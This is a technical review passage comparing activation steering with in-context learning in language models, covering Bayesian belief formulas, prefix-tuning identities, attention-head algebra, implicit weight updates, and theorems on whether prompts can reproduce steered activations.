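Bigelow and colleagues' formula excludes an interaction between the two methods. It requires steering to add the same amount at every shot count, so that the curves for different steering strengths run parallel on the log-odds scale. This would not hold if steering worked like adding four more examples to the prompt. The evidence would then be √(N + 4), so steering would add 2 with no examples but only √20 − √16, or about 0.47, after 16 examples. It would also not hold if steering made the model give each example more weight, which would raise γ.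 Steering would then do nothing at zero shots and more with every shot after that. The accurate crossovers suggest that the addition is roughly constant. Fitting the two alternatives to the same data would show how strongly the measurements favour a constant addition, which a correlation of 0.98 can't show by itself.

"Prior" is a reasonable name for a contribution that doesn't depend on the number of examples. But the formula applies only to behaviour, so four examples and a vector at strength 1 could produce the same probability through quite different activations. Some researchers argue that no prompt produces the activations that steering does.

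### Whether the examples act as evidence

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the premise that in-context learning is Bayesian. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions must stay the same on average after it updates on data it simulated itself. Suppose a learner gives a coin a 0.7 chance of landing heads. If it simulates the next toss from that prediction and updates on the result, its new prediction must still average 0.7 across the simulated tosses, because its own guesses contain no new information about the coin. In three experiments, language models violated this property. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

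Bigelow and colleagues could accept this result and keep their formula, because they fitted it to averages over many prompts. They point out that groups of people can behave optimally on average even when the individuals don't, and that the same may be true of language models. But this defence weakens the claim, because the formula would then describe a model's average response across many prompts, and its response to any one prompt might involve nothing like Bayes' rule.

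The persona prompts also don't test the effect of conflicting answers on the evidence term, because every answer in them fits the persona. For a mixed prompt, the formula subtracts the number of conflicting answers from the number of fitting ones and multiplies the result by γN^(−α), so each conflicting answer cancels one fitting answer. With the invented values, 12 fitting and 4 conflicting answers would give (12 − 4)/4 = 2 units of evidence, compared with 4 units for 16 fitting answers.

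*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* gives some reason to doubt this symmetry. In three learning tasks from cognitive psychology, language models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from outcomes that were worse. The pattern reversed for feedback about counterfactual outcomes and disappeared when the task implied no agency. The result may not carry over to persona prompts, because the answers in them aren't rewards, but it does show that the framing of a task can change how much a model learns from the same information.

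The term γN^(1−α) also implies that adding examples that fit the concept always helps, if only a little. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested prompts with up to 16 examples. For coarse targets, the first few examples gave most of the benefit, and then it levelled off. This could fit the formula, because probabilities flatten out near 1. For fine-grained targets, extra examples sometimes made the results worse, which the formula can't explain. The study suggests that extra examples bring in superficial features, which the model then imitates. In Bayesian terms, the examples would be evidence for more than one concept, and a choice between c and c′ can't represent that.

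### Where steering stops adding a constant

The steering term fails at large strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the persona's answer eventually falls back to 0.5, even with very long prompts. The strength at which this happens depends on the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B it was higher for narcissism, which also responded less to small strengths and needed more examples.

A result from Taimeskhanov and colleagues helps to explain this. They prove that when the experimenter steers every token, the output at extreme strengths depends only on the vector and not on the prompt, because transformers rescale activations before using them and a very large vector swamps everything else. Suppose the steered model answers "Yes" with the same probability q to every question. It then matches the persona with probability q on the half of the questions where the persona would say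 "Yes" and 1 − q on the other half, which averages to 0.5 for any q. The fall to 0.5 is therefore what one would expect from a model that has stopped responding to the question, and doesn't indicate an evenly balanced belief in the persona.

Bigelow and colleagues restrict their account to the range in which belief changes steadily with strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, model the breakdown as well. They used the same layers of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and one of their tasks was also about psychopathy. The log-odds rose linearly at small strengths, then bent and finally levelled off. They fitted the curves with

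log-odds = (context term + a·m) · D(m) + b.

The context term depends on the unsteered activation. D(m) is close to 1 at small steering strengths and shrinks as activations move away from those the model normally produces. For difference-of-means vectors on the psychopathy task, the formula explained 97% of the variance in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, though it has more free parameters than the straight line.

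D(m) also multiplies the context term, so strong steering should weaken the effect of the prompt. If D(m) is 0.5, examples that would otherwise contribute 4 units contribute only 2. The effects of steering and examples then no longer add, and calling steering a change in the prior becomes misleading, because changing a prior doesn't reduce the weight of the evidence. This follows from Xu and colleagues' formula but still needs a direct test, because they varied only the steering strength and not the number of examples.

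Strong steering also damages the text. Xu and colleagues measured the total probability the model gave to a matched pair of valid answers, one for the concept and one against it. This total was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. If steering only changed the model's belief about a persona, the model should still be able to write a coherent answer. An experiment that looks only at "Yes" and "No" may miss this damage.

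### Beliefs with more than two options

Even moderate steering may produce the wrong belief when the belief isn't a simple yes or no. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, including its mean and spread. The model's activations for different means lay along a curve.

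They then computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations for a mean of 300 to those for a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Adding half of this vector to an activation for 300 should give a mean of 500. But the path between the two sets of activations is curved, so moving in a straight line took the activation off the path, and steered predictions centred on 500 were much more spread out than intended. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. A prompt with numbers drawn around 500 gives the model both the right mean and the right spread, so prompting and steering can produce the same mean but different beliefs about the distribution.

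Sarfati's group shares several members with the team behind the belief account. Its result narrows that account but doesn't contradict it. A single log-odds value can't reveal an unwanted change in spread, because the probability of a two-way belief also determines its spread. The flipped-label task has three possible answers, but the experimenters steered between only two labellings and measured the probability of the flipped label. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a richer belief, a probability distribution over a space of six emotions that changes as a model reads a story. Extending the steering formula to such a space would require a direction for each way the belief can change, and these directions might depend on the current belief.

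Phi-4-mini, the small model that steering didn't clearly move, poses a different problem. Bigelow and colleagues raise the possibility that such a model doesn't represent the concept at all. Their formula can account for the failure by setting *a* to zero, so the failure doesn't refute their view. But if examples did give that model the persona, the shared account would explain only the effect of examples in that model until someone found a steering vector that worked.

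### Testing the steering slope

The clearest test of the account is whether the effect of steering changes with the number of examples. The account's formula uses the same value of a for every shot count. If a separate fit at 64 shots gave half the slope found at zero shots, steering and examples would interact, and steering would not be changing the prior in the way the account describes. Xu and colleagues' formula predicts such an interaction once D(m) starts to fall, because the same reduction in D(m) removes more from a large context term than from a small one.

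Averaging probabilities across questions makes this test unreliable. Suppose a model's log-odds are −4 on one question and 4 on another. The average probability is 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of 0. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds on each question, the probabilities become 0.12 and 0.998. Their average is about 0.56, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.23, far less than the shift of 2 on each question. The size of this gap depends on how widely the questions differ in log-odds, which may change as examples accumulate. The slope for the averages could therefore change with N even if a is constant on every question, or look constant when the individual slopes are not.

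Measuring the slope on individual questions would avoid this, but results at that level are already hard to reconcile with the account. Bigelow and colleagues derive the same shift a·m for every input, whereas Tan and colleagues' vectors shifted the model's answers the wrong way on many questions. So a is at best an average over questions whose slopes differ and sometimes have opposite signs.

A better experiment would follow the same questions from 0 to 128 shots and estimate the slope for each at small steering strengths. With many examples in the prompt, the experimenter would need negative strengths to keep the probabilities away from 1, where large differences in log-odds are hard to see. The account could be adjusted to fit slopes that differ between questions by giving each question its own value of a, but slopes that consistently shrink or grow as the same question gets more examples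 would contradict it.

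## The view that a prompt is itself an edit to activations

Bigelow and colleagues' belief account covers a model's answers but does not specify what happens to the activations behind them. A third view describes a prompt by how it changes the activations of later tokens, rather than by its wording. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) takes this view and treats in-context learning as a form of activation steering that the language model itself carries out.

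### The prompt-induced shift

Let x be the original prompt and x′ the same prompt with an instruction or examples added. The model writes a response to x′. To measure the prompt-induced shift, the experimenter runs the model over this response twice, once after x′ and once after x. At a given token and layer, the shift is

Δ = h(after x′) − h(after x).

The response must be the same text in both runs, because otherwise the subtraction would compare activations of different words. Rearranging the definition gives h(after x′) = h(after x) + Δ, which has the form of activation steering, with Δ in place of m·d.

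This is true of any prompt, even a string of random characters, because any vector can be subtracted from another of the same size. It becomes a claim about language models only when combined with a claim about how Δ behaves. Heyman and Vandeputte show that adding a constant vector at one layer would reproduce the shift there under two assumptions, that Δ has the same direction at every token and that it has the same length at every token. They reject the second because the shifts they measured were large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

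They also distinguish two versions of the shift. The accumulated shift, defined above, includes everything the prompt has done from the first layer up to layer l. The local shift isolates what layer l contributes. To measure it, the experimenter feeds the prompted run's activations into layer l, but replaces those of the added prompt with activations from an unsteered run, then subtracts the result from the ordinary prompted run. Steering at a single layer has to reproduce the accumulated shift, while steering at every layer has to reproduce the local shifts, because adding the accumulated shift at each layer would count the effects of early layers repeatedly.

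### What one added token does to a head's output

The local shift comes from the attention heads, and for a single head the algebra is short. Let o be the head's output without the prompt, and S the sum of its attention weights before it scales them to add up to 1. Now add a prompt token with weight a_p and value v, and leave the other tokens' activations unchanged. The new output is

(S·o + a_p·v) / (S + a_p).

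The added token's share of the attention is λ = a_p / (S + a_p). With this, the new output becomes

(1 − λ)o + λv = o + λ(v − o),

so the shift is λ(v − o).

With o = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and λ = 0.25, the head's output moves a quarter of the way from o towards v, to (0.75, 0.25), which is a shift of (−0.25, 0.25). A fixed steering vector added to the head's output would produce the same shift whatever o is.

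The share λ depends on which token is doing the attending, because the weights come from that token's query. A share of 0.25 could arise from S = 3 and a_p = 1. If another token's query matches the prompt's key better, so that a_p = 3 while S stays at 3, its share is 0.5. The output without the prompt also differs between tokens:

| Attending token | Output without prompt | λ | Output with prompt | Shift |
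|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | (−0.50, 0.50) |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.25 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

One added token therefore shifts A and B by different amounts and does not shift C. With a longer prompt, λ is the total share of attention on the added tokens, and v is the weighted average of their values. This average also depends on the query, so different tokens can move towards different points.

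### Prefixes and their limits

This identity is older than the debate about steering. It comes from research on prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). Their method leaves a model's weights alone and trains a short series of vectors, which the experimenter places in front of the keys and values at every layer. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rewrote the output of a head with a prefix as

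(1 − λ(x))h + λ(x)Δh,

where x is the attending token's input to the layer, h is the output without the prefix and Δh is the weighted average of the prefix's values. (Their Δh corresponds to v here, and not to the shift.)

He et al. pointed out that this closely resembles an adapter, a small trained module that adds a correction to a layer's output. An adapter compresses the activation into a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result again. A prefix does much the same, and its length corresponds to the number of values in the compressed version. With five prefix vectors, for example, Δh is always a mixture of the same five value vectors. But a prefix also scales down the original output, and it can change only the outputs of attention heads, while an adapter can also modify the output of a feed-forward block.

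A text prompt at the front of the input is a restricted kind of prefix. It affects later tokens only through extra keys and values at each layer, and the model computes these from actual words. A text prompt in this position therefore can't do anything that a trained prefix can't. *Prefix-Tuning* accordingly ranks text prompts as the least expressive option, trained embeddings at the input next, and trained vectors at every layer as the most expressive.

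Within one layer, a prefix cannot change the relative attention a head gives the existing tokens. If the head gives one word twice the weight of another, it still does so after the prefix is added, because the query and the two words' keys have not changed. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued in 2023 that a prefix can only bias the activations of an attention layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* questions whether this explains the weak results of prefix-tuning, since a prefix also re-weights the original output and adds a bias that differs from query to query. The identity supports both points. The restriction is also weaker in a deep model, because the shift from layer 1 changes the queries and keys in layer 2, which can change the relative attention there. Steering can change it in the first layer after the edit by changing the edited token's key.

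*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a limit on prefix tuning that depth did not remove. The researchers trained networks to predict tosses of coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then tuned prefixes to adapt the networks to a mixture of just two coins, which improved the predictions but could not make them optimal.

An example with invented biases shows why adding ordinary tosses to the prompt would fail. Suppose two equally likely coins land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.68 after one head and 0.80 after ten, and it never exceeds 0.80 because neither coin's bias does. An ideal predictor trained on all biases gives 0.67 and 0.92. Putting two heads and two tails first lowers these to 0.57 and 0.81, which brings the second estimate close to the best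 one but makes the first too low. Added tosses can concentrate the predictor's probability around one bias but can't split it between two. A trained prefix had the same limit, even though it doesn't have to look like any series of real tosses. Retraining the weights is more flexible because it can change how the network updates its predictions.

### When one edited token can replace an added one

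The attention identity describes the effect of a prompt, and Zhu and Zhu's theorem concerns whether steering can reproduce it. The head from the beginning of the report illustrates their construction. It gave equal weight to tokens with values 2 and 4, and its output rose from 3 to 5 when the prompt added a third token with value 9. Zhu and Zhu edit an existing token, here the one with value 4, so that it contributes as much as the original token and the added token together. The edited token has their combined weight, 1 + 1 = 2, and the weighted average of their values, 6.5. The output is then (1·2 + 2·6.5)/3 = 5, the same as with the prompt.

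The steering vector r has two parts. One moves the edited token's activation some of the way towards that of the prompt token, which gives it the right value. The other corrects the token's attention weight without changing its value, so the theorem requires a direction z in activation space that leaves the value unchanged but changes how well the token's key matches the query. That is, W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h)ᵀ W_K z ≠ 0, where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and h is the attending token's activation. Many directions leave the value unchanged, since a value normally has far fewer dimensions than an activation, and the condition fails only if none of them affects the match with the query.

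For example, suppose each activation has a value and a key, and a token's weight is e raised to the power of query times key. The existing tokens are (2, 0) and (4, 0), the prompt token is (9, 0), and the query is 1, so all three weights are 1. The first part of r is (2.5, 0). The second part is (0, log 2), or about (0, 0.69), which doubles the edited token's weight. Adding both parts to (4, 0) gives about (6.5, 0.69).

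This r gives a match when the query is 1, but other tokens have other queries. The match still holds for a new query if neither the ratio of the prompt token's weight to the unedited token's weight nor the factor by which the edit multiplies the token's weight changes. Each of these puts one linear condition on the change in the query, so a query with 128 numbers can change freely in 126 or 127 dimensions without breaking the match.

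The toy head's queries are single numbers, so it has no such freedom. At a query of 2, the prompted output is still 5 because the original keys are all 0. The edited token's weight rises to 4, however, which makes the steered output 5.6. At a query of 0, the steered output is 4.25. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most a constant times the distance from the nearest query that preserves the match. The error also never exceeds the largest distance between any two of the original values, which is 7 here. For queries one unit away, the first bound is about 1.2, and the actual errors are 0.6 and 0.75.

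The theorem extends to longer prompts and to steering several tokens with the same vector. But each additional token can have its own key, which adds another condition on the query, so the match tends to hold for a smaller set of queries.

Real layers also have many heads, and one steering vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a layer with two heads in which an edit can reproduce the prompt's effect on either head alone, but not on both at once. Each activation has two numbers. One head uses the first number as the value and the second as the key, and the other head does the reverse. The token available for editing and the added prompt token are both at (−1, −1), and a further token is at (0, 0). Adding the prompt token brings both heads' outputs to about −0.42. Matching this by steering would require making both numbers more negative, but each number is also the other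 head's key, so lowering it reduces that head's attention to the edited token. The lowest output that steering can produce in both heads together is about −0.28. In a real layer, the heads' errors may partly cancel when their contributions are added, so a mismatch in individual heads doesn't rule out a match for the whole layer.

### The attention test on OLMo 3 7B

Zhu and Zhu checked this geometry on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B. They used the model's real attention computation, including the normalisation and token position information that the proofs leave out. As the theory predicts, lengthening the prompt or steering more tokens reduced the dimension of the set of queries that preserve the match.

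They then took a four-token prompt, steered one input token and three generated ones, and fitted a vector that approximately matched the prompted output for one query. The error grew as the query moved further from the matching set. They also lengthened the prompt while steering only the last input token, and separately steered more tokens while keeping a single prompt token. In both cases, the error generally grew with the number of tokens.

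These results support the theory's account of when a match fails. They are weaker evidence that steering and prompting resemble each other in practice, because Zhu and Zhu fitted the vector to the prompt's effect. In a separate, more direct test using a safety prompt, they solved for the vector that best matched the prompted attention output across all heads and compared it with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer they tested. They call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix, which is the safer description.

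The theorem assumes that the query and the context's activations are fixed, but both change in a full run. Suppose an edit at layer 10 gives the last token the same attention output as the prompt would. Tokens between the edit and the last one have their own queries, some of which may lie outside the matching set. The activations of those tokens then differ from those in the prompted run, and the last token attends to them in layer 11. The steered run also needs another edit at layer 11, because the prompted run still has its extra token there. One could look for a new vector at every layer, but Zhu and Zhu have not shown that this would work. They found experimentally that steering a single token often keeps much of the control over behaviour, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

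### Context as a change to the next weight matrix

In a transformer, the feed-forward block first multiplies the attention output vector by a weight matrix W. Adding a prompt changes that vector but not W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that removing the prompt and changing W instead can give the same product.

Let a be the attention output without the prompt and a + δ the output with it. The new matrix W + ΔW has to satisfy (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). Their solution is

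ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This matrix has rank one, and its product with any input is a multiple of Wδ. Token A from the table serves as a check, with a = (1, 0) and δ = (−0.25, 0.25). Take

W = [[2, 0], [0, 4]].

With the prompt, the product is W(0.75, 0.25) = (1.5, 1). For the other route, Wδ = (−0.5, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1, so ΔW = [[−0.5, 0], [1, 0]]. The new matrix is

W + ΔW = [[1.5, 0], [1, 4]],

and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1.5, 1) again.

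In a standard transformer this isn't quite enough, because part of δ bypasses the feed-forward block through the residual stream. Dherin and colleagues therefore also add δ itself to the block's output, and note that this second term resembles a steering vector. They prove that making both changes at every layer reproduces the output of a whole stack of layers. As expected from the proof, in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the layer outputs with the prompt matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million.

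### Whether the weight update explains anything

A matrix of this kind exists for any two vectors, as long as the first is not zero. The identity therefore holds for an untrained network with a meaningless prompt as well as for a trained model that learns a task from examples. The matrix is also not unique. In the example, the second column of ΔW could hold any numbers, because the second entry of (1, 0) is zero.

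The update also differs from token to token. Suppose another token, D, has the attention output (1, 1) without the prompt. With the same v and λ, the prompt changes this to (0.75, 1), and multiplying by W gives (1.5, 4). But the matrix computed for A gives (1.5, 5). No other single matrix would work for A, C and D either. Without the prompt, D's output is the sum of A's and C's, so any matrix that is right for A and C gives D (1.5, 1) + (0, 4) = (1.5, 5). Adding a fixed vector after the multiplication would fix this example, but only because all three tokens have the same λ, which tokens generally don't.

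Dherin and colleagues concede most of this. They call the update "implicit" because the model never computes it, and state that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights. They choose their matrix because it changes W less than any other matrix that works, as measured by the sum of the squared entries of the change. It also doesn't alter how W acts on inputs at right angles to a. They show that the updates from successive prompt tokens have the form of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network in small steps, but add that any series of updates can be written in this form.

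Their positive case rests on the updates in trained networks. They gave a transformer example pairs from a linear regression task and computed the implicit update after each pair. They also fine-tuned a copy of the network on the same pairs. Both procedures reduced the error on new queries in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that processes tokens one after another, the updates didn't stabilize as the context grew. So the updates can reveal something about how a particular network learns from its context, even though the identity alone can't.

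They also tried to replace the token-specific updates with one matrix per context. They computed exact updates for up to 100 sample queries and fitted the single matrix that best reproduced them all. With more sample queries, the fitted matrix worked better on 100 new queries and approached the accuracy of the model with its full context. This is the most relevant result for steering, because a steering vector is also meant to work on unseen inputs. But the network had a single layer and did only linear regression, where one fixed rule connects all the inputs to their answers.

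In their conclusion, Dherin and colleagues present steering vectors and rank-one weight edits as aspects of the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its context. The identity can't support this claim, because it holds whatever the model's mechanism is. Evidence would have to come from studying the updates in language models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides a tool for studying them by extending the identity from the last token to every position, again with a rank-one update, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

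## The view that steering reaches states no prompt can produce

Zhu and Zhu asked whether an edit to a model's activations can replace a prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that a prompt almost surely can't replace an edit, because no text produces the activations that a model has after steering. They conclude that steering and in-context learning are different mechanisms, and warn against treating successful steering as evidence of what users could achieve with prompts.

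### Prompts as points in a continuous space

Mishra and colleagues start by counting prompts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000 prompts of one token and about 16 billion of two. The total is finite if prompt length is limited. Without a limit it is infinite but countable, meaning that all prompts could be listed in a sequence. Each prompt produces one activation for its last token at a given layer. Activations are vectors of real numbers, which form a continuum, so nearly all points in activation space correspond to no prompt. Mishra and colleagues call these regions "holes". The paper's title refers to the term "surjective", which describes a mapping that reaches every point of its target space.

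The next premise is that two different prompts almost surely have different activations. It comes from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability 0 of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations.

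In a model with two weights, if one prompt has the activation w₁w₂ and another has w₁², the two are equal only if w₁ = 0 or w₁ = w₂. These conditions are two lines in the plane of possible weights, and a random point almost surely misses both. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the weights still almost surely avoid such matches after any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also compared the activations of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two the same. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.129.

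The last premise is that adding a steering vector almost surely doesn't turn one prompt's activation into another's. If an experimenter edits a single position, where the activation is r, the result equals another prompt's activation r′ only if the vector is exactly r′ − r. Each prompt is therefore matched by only one vector. Since there are countably many prompts, there are countably many such vectors, and a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

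### What the three theorems cover

Mishra and colleagues assume that the experimenter steers every token, so each steered activation also depends on the steered activations before it. Their first theorem applies when the steering vector is drawn at random, for instance from a normal distribution. In that case, for any two prompts and any position in each, the steered activation in one almost surely differs from the unsteered activation in the other.

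Real steering vectors aren't random. A difference of mean activations depends on the same weights as the activations it modifies, so adding it to one prompt's activation might produce another prompt's activation by construction. This does happen if the vector comes from a single pair of prompts. For example, if the vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", adding it to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love", whatever the weights are.

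The second theorem, on difference-of-means vectors, excludes this case by requiring at least two examples in both the positive and negative sets. It also assumes that the examples vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every example of either set. Mishra and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic. Read literally, the second fails for chat models, because chat software places every prompt between the same special markers. The failure is probably harmless, since the proof mainly uses the assumption to exclude coincidences, such as all positive examples ending in one token and all negative examples in another.

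The third theorem says that even if an adversary chooses a vector that makes the steered activation equal a prompted one at some position, the activations almost surely differ at the next position. For example, suppose the prompted activations equal the unsteered ones plus (1, 0) at one token and plus (0, 2) at the next. If we ignore how the first edit affects the second token, adding (1, 0) at both tokens reproduces the prompted activation only at the first.

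This result depends on using the same vector at every token. If the experimenter can choose a new vector for each token, adding the shift the prompt causes at each token of a response reproduces the prompted activations exactly. The theorems therefore apply to steering with a constant vector, not to activation editing in general. They also apply only to text prompts, since a trained prefix can consist of any vectors.

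The proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round them. Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers with very few bits, and this much coarser rounding could make two different activations identical. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover quantisation, although their experiments gave similar results on a 4-bit version of Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions between prompts after quantising model weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) rounded the activations themselves and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. It also proves that prompts remain distinct if rounding moves each activation by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

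### Trying to turn steered activations back into text

Mishra and colleagues tested their claim with SipIt, an algorithm that Nikolaou's group designed to recover a prompt from its activations at one layer. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. Searching one position at a time works because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

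The experiment used the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The researchers chose small models because the search takes a lot of compute. They steered with either the refusal direction, whose removal makes a model refuse less, or a vector for an "evil" persona, and tested each on ten prompts.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. With steered activations it failed at the first token every time, because even the closest token's activation was far from the steered one. The researchers then took the closest token at each position. These tokens usually spelled the original prompt exactly, and otherwise differed from it at a few positions. For example, when a user asked how to get ahead in a career quickly, the persona vector made Llama recommend sabotage. The closest tokens spelled the same question, which Llama answered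 without steering by giving advice about clear goals and skills. Increasing the steering strength didn't bring other tokens closer.

Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in an unnatural way that no other prompt can imitate. But simple geometry can also explain it. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still finds the right token if the error in an activation is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens. For larger errors, whether it finds the right token depends on the error's direction. Suppose two tokens have the activations (0, 0) and (10, 0), and steering adds (0, 100) to the first. The steered activation is 100 away from the first token's original activation and about 100.5 away from the second's. The first token stays closest at any steering strength because the steering vector is at right angles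 to the difference between the two original activations. The experiment therefore suggests that steering mostly preserves each token's identity, as an instruction placed before the question presumably would.

SipIt also searches only prompts of the same length as the original. At the first position, these prompts can produce only one activation per token in the vocabulary, so an exact match was unlikely. Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts by adding many-shot prefixes, but these also failed to match the steered activations.

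A useful control would be to put an ordinary instruction before the question, then run SipIt on the question's activations without giving it the instruction. Injectivity implies that SipIt would find no exact match there either, and the closest tokens might again spell the question. In that case, the test would make ordinary prompting look as unnatural as steering.

### The criticism of the belief account

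Mishra and colleagues call Bigelow and colleagues' belief account a useful abstraction, but argue that it does not hold for the model's internal activations, because if no prompt can produce the steered activations, no series of examples can either. They compare the account to earlier claims that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, which relied on idealised equivalences that later work found hard to reproduce in real models.

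Mishra and colleagues deny that steering and prompting produce the same internal states. This doesn't contradict the belief formula, which makes the weaker claim that their effects on behaviour match. Mishra and colleagues also write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but their theorems don't support this claim because they are about activations, not outputs.

The same distinction limits what the theorems imply for safety. They don't rule out a prompt that has the same effect as steering, so they are no evidence that a model is safe when users can reach it only through text. Mishra and colleagues are right, though, that successful steering doesn't prove such a prompt exists.

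### Exact equality also separates prompts from each other

The injectivity result that supports the argument about steering also implies that "Answer in French, please" and "Please answer in French" almost surely give different activations, as do two prompts with the same examples in a different order. If sameness requires equal activations, then no two prompts do the same thing, and the test can't separate steering from ordinary prompting. Exactly one prompt still produces each prompted state and none produces a steered state, but this doesn't tell us how close the steered state is to the nearest prompted one.

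In the theorems, a prompt reaches a steered activation only if it produces exactly that activation, so the size of the steering vector doesn't matter. A random vector with a length of one billionth moves an activation off the set of prompted activations as surely as a large one does, although it would hardly ever change the model's answer. Mishra and colleagues had to allow for small differences in their own experiment, because running many inputs through a model in one batch changes the activations slightly. They accepted a token as a match if it was about ten times closer than the next best.

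A model can also use an activation normally even if no prompt produces it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. After the model wrote this bit, they edited the activation at that token to encode the opposite value, but left the token itself unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Comparable edits in unrelated directions had this effect about 2% of the time. The edited activation presumably matches no prompt exactly, since it encodes the opposite value from the token at its position.

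What matters more, then, is how close a prompt can come to a steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave this to future work.

### When different activations give similar outputs

Two activations can be far apart and still produce similar outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different steering vectors have the same effect, so one can't tell from a model's behaviour which vector produced it.

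The proof assumes that the model is locally linear, meaning that small changes to an activation change the logits in proportion. Let J be the matrix of the rates at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. Adding m·d to the activation then changes the logits by about m·Jd. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then d and d + v₀ have the same effect on the logits.

Suppose again that the log-odds of "yes" are the sum of an activation's two numbers. The steering vectors (1, 0) and (101, −100) both raise the log-odds by 1, although they are about 141 apart. In a real model, J changes from one activation to the next, so the approximation may fail over such a distance.

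The proof also needs a vector v₀ that has no effect on any prompt, and it isn't clear that one exists. A model has many more logits than numbers in an activation, so J may have no exact null directions, only directions with a weak effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of null directions from how activations varied over 200 prompts. That variation doesn't directly show which changes leave the output the same, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two coincide.

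They also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and scored the outputs with classifiers. On average, the trait scores changed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which by convention is negligible. In another test, they compared difference-of-means vectors with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Such small differences are informative only if both vectors changed the trait substantially compared with no steering.

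The logits give less support. Adding a perpendicular vector of matched length moved Qwen's next-token logits 85–105% as far as steering had, and Llama's 54–84% as far. The altered vectors therefore had similar effects on the trait but not on the output as a whole. Shih and colleagues found that whether different vectors have similar effects, even on a single task, depends on the model. Three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the task's function vector in a Qwen model, but none did in a Llama model.

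A steered activation that no prompt can produce may still lead to nearly the same output as a prompt. Let e be the steered activation minus the activation under some prompt. Mishra and colleagues' theorems imply that e is almost surely not zero. To a first approximation, the difference in logits is Je, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. Je can be small even if e is large, or large even if e is small, depending on how sensitive the output is to the direction of e. The approximation becomes less reliable as the two activations move apart, so strong steering needs a direct comparison of outputs.

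### Which distances to compare

Shih and colleagues compared the effect of steering with the effect of a prompt. They used function vectors for two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. For each of 64 queries per model, they compared the last token's activation after correct examples with its activation after examples with shuffled answers. They also added the function vector to the run with shuffled answers.

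| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance between the prompts' activations | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the function vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of the full vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect at the prompts' distance | 0.7% | 1.7% |

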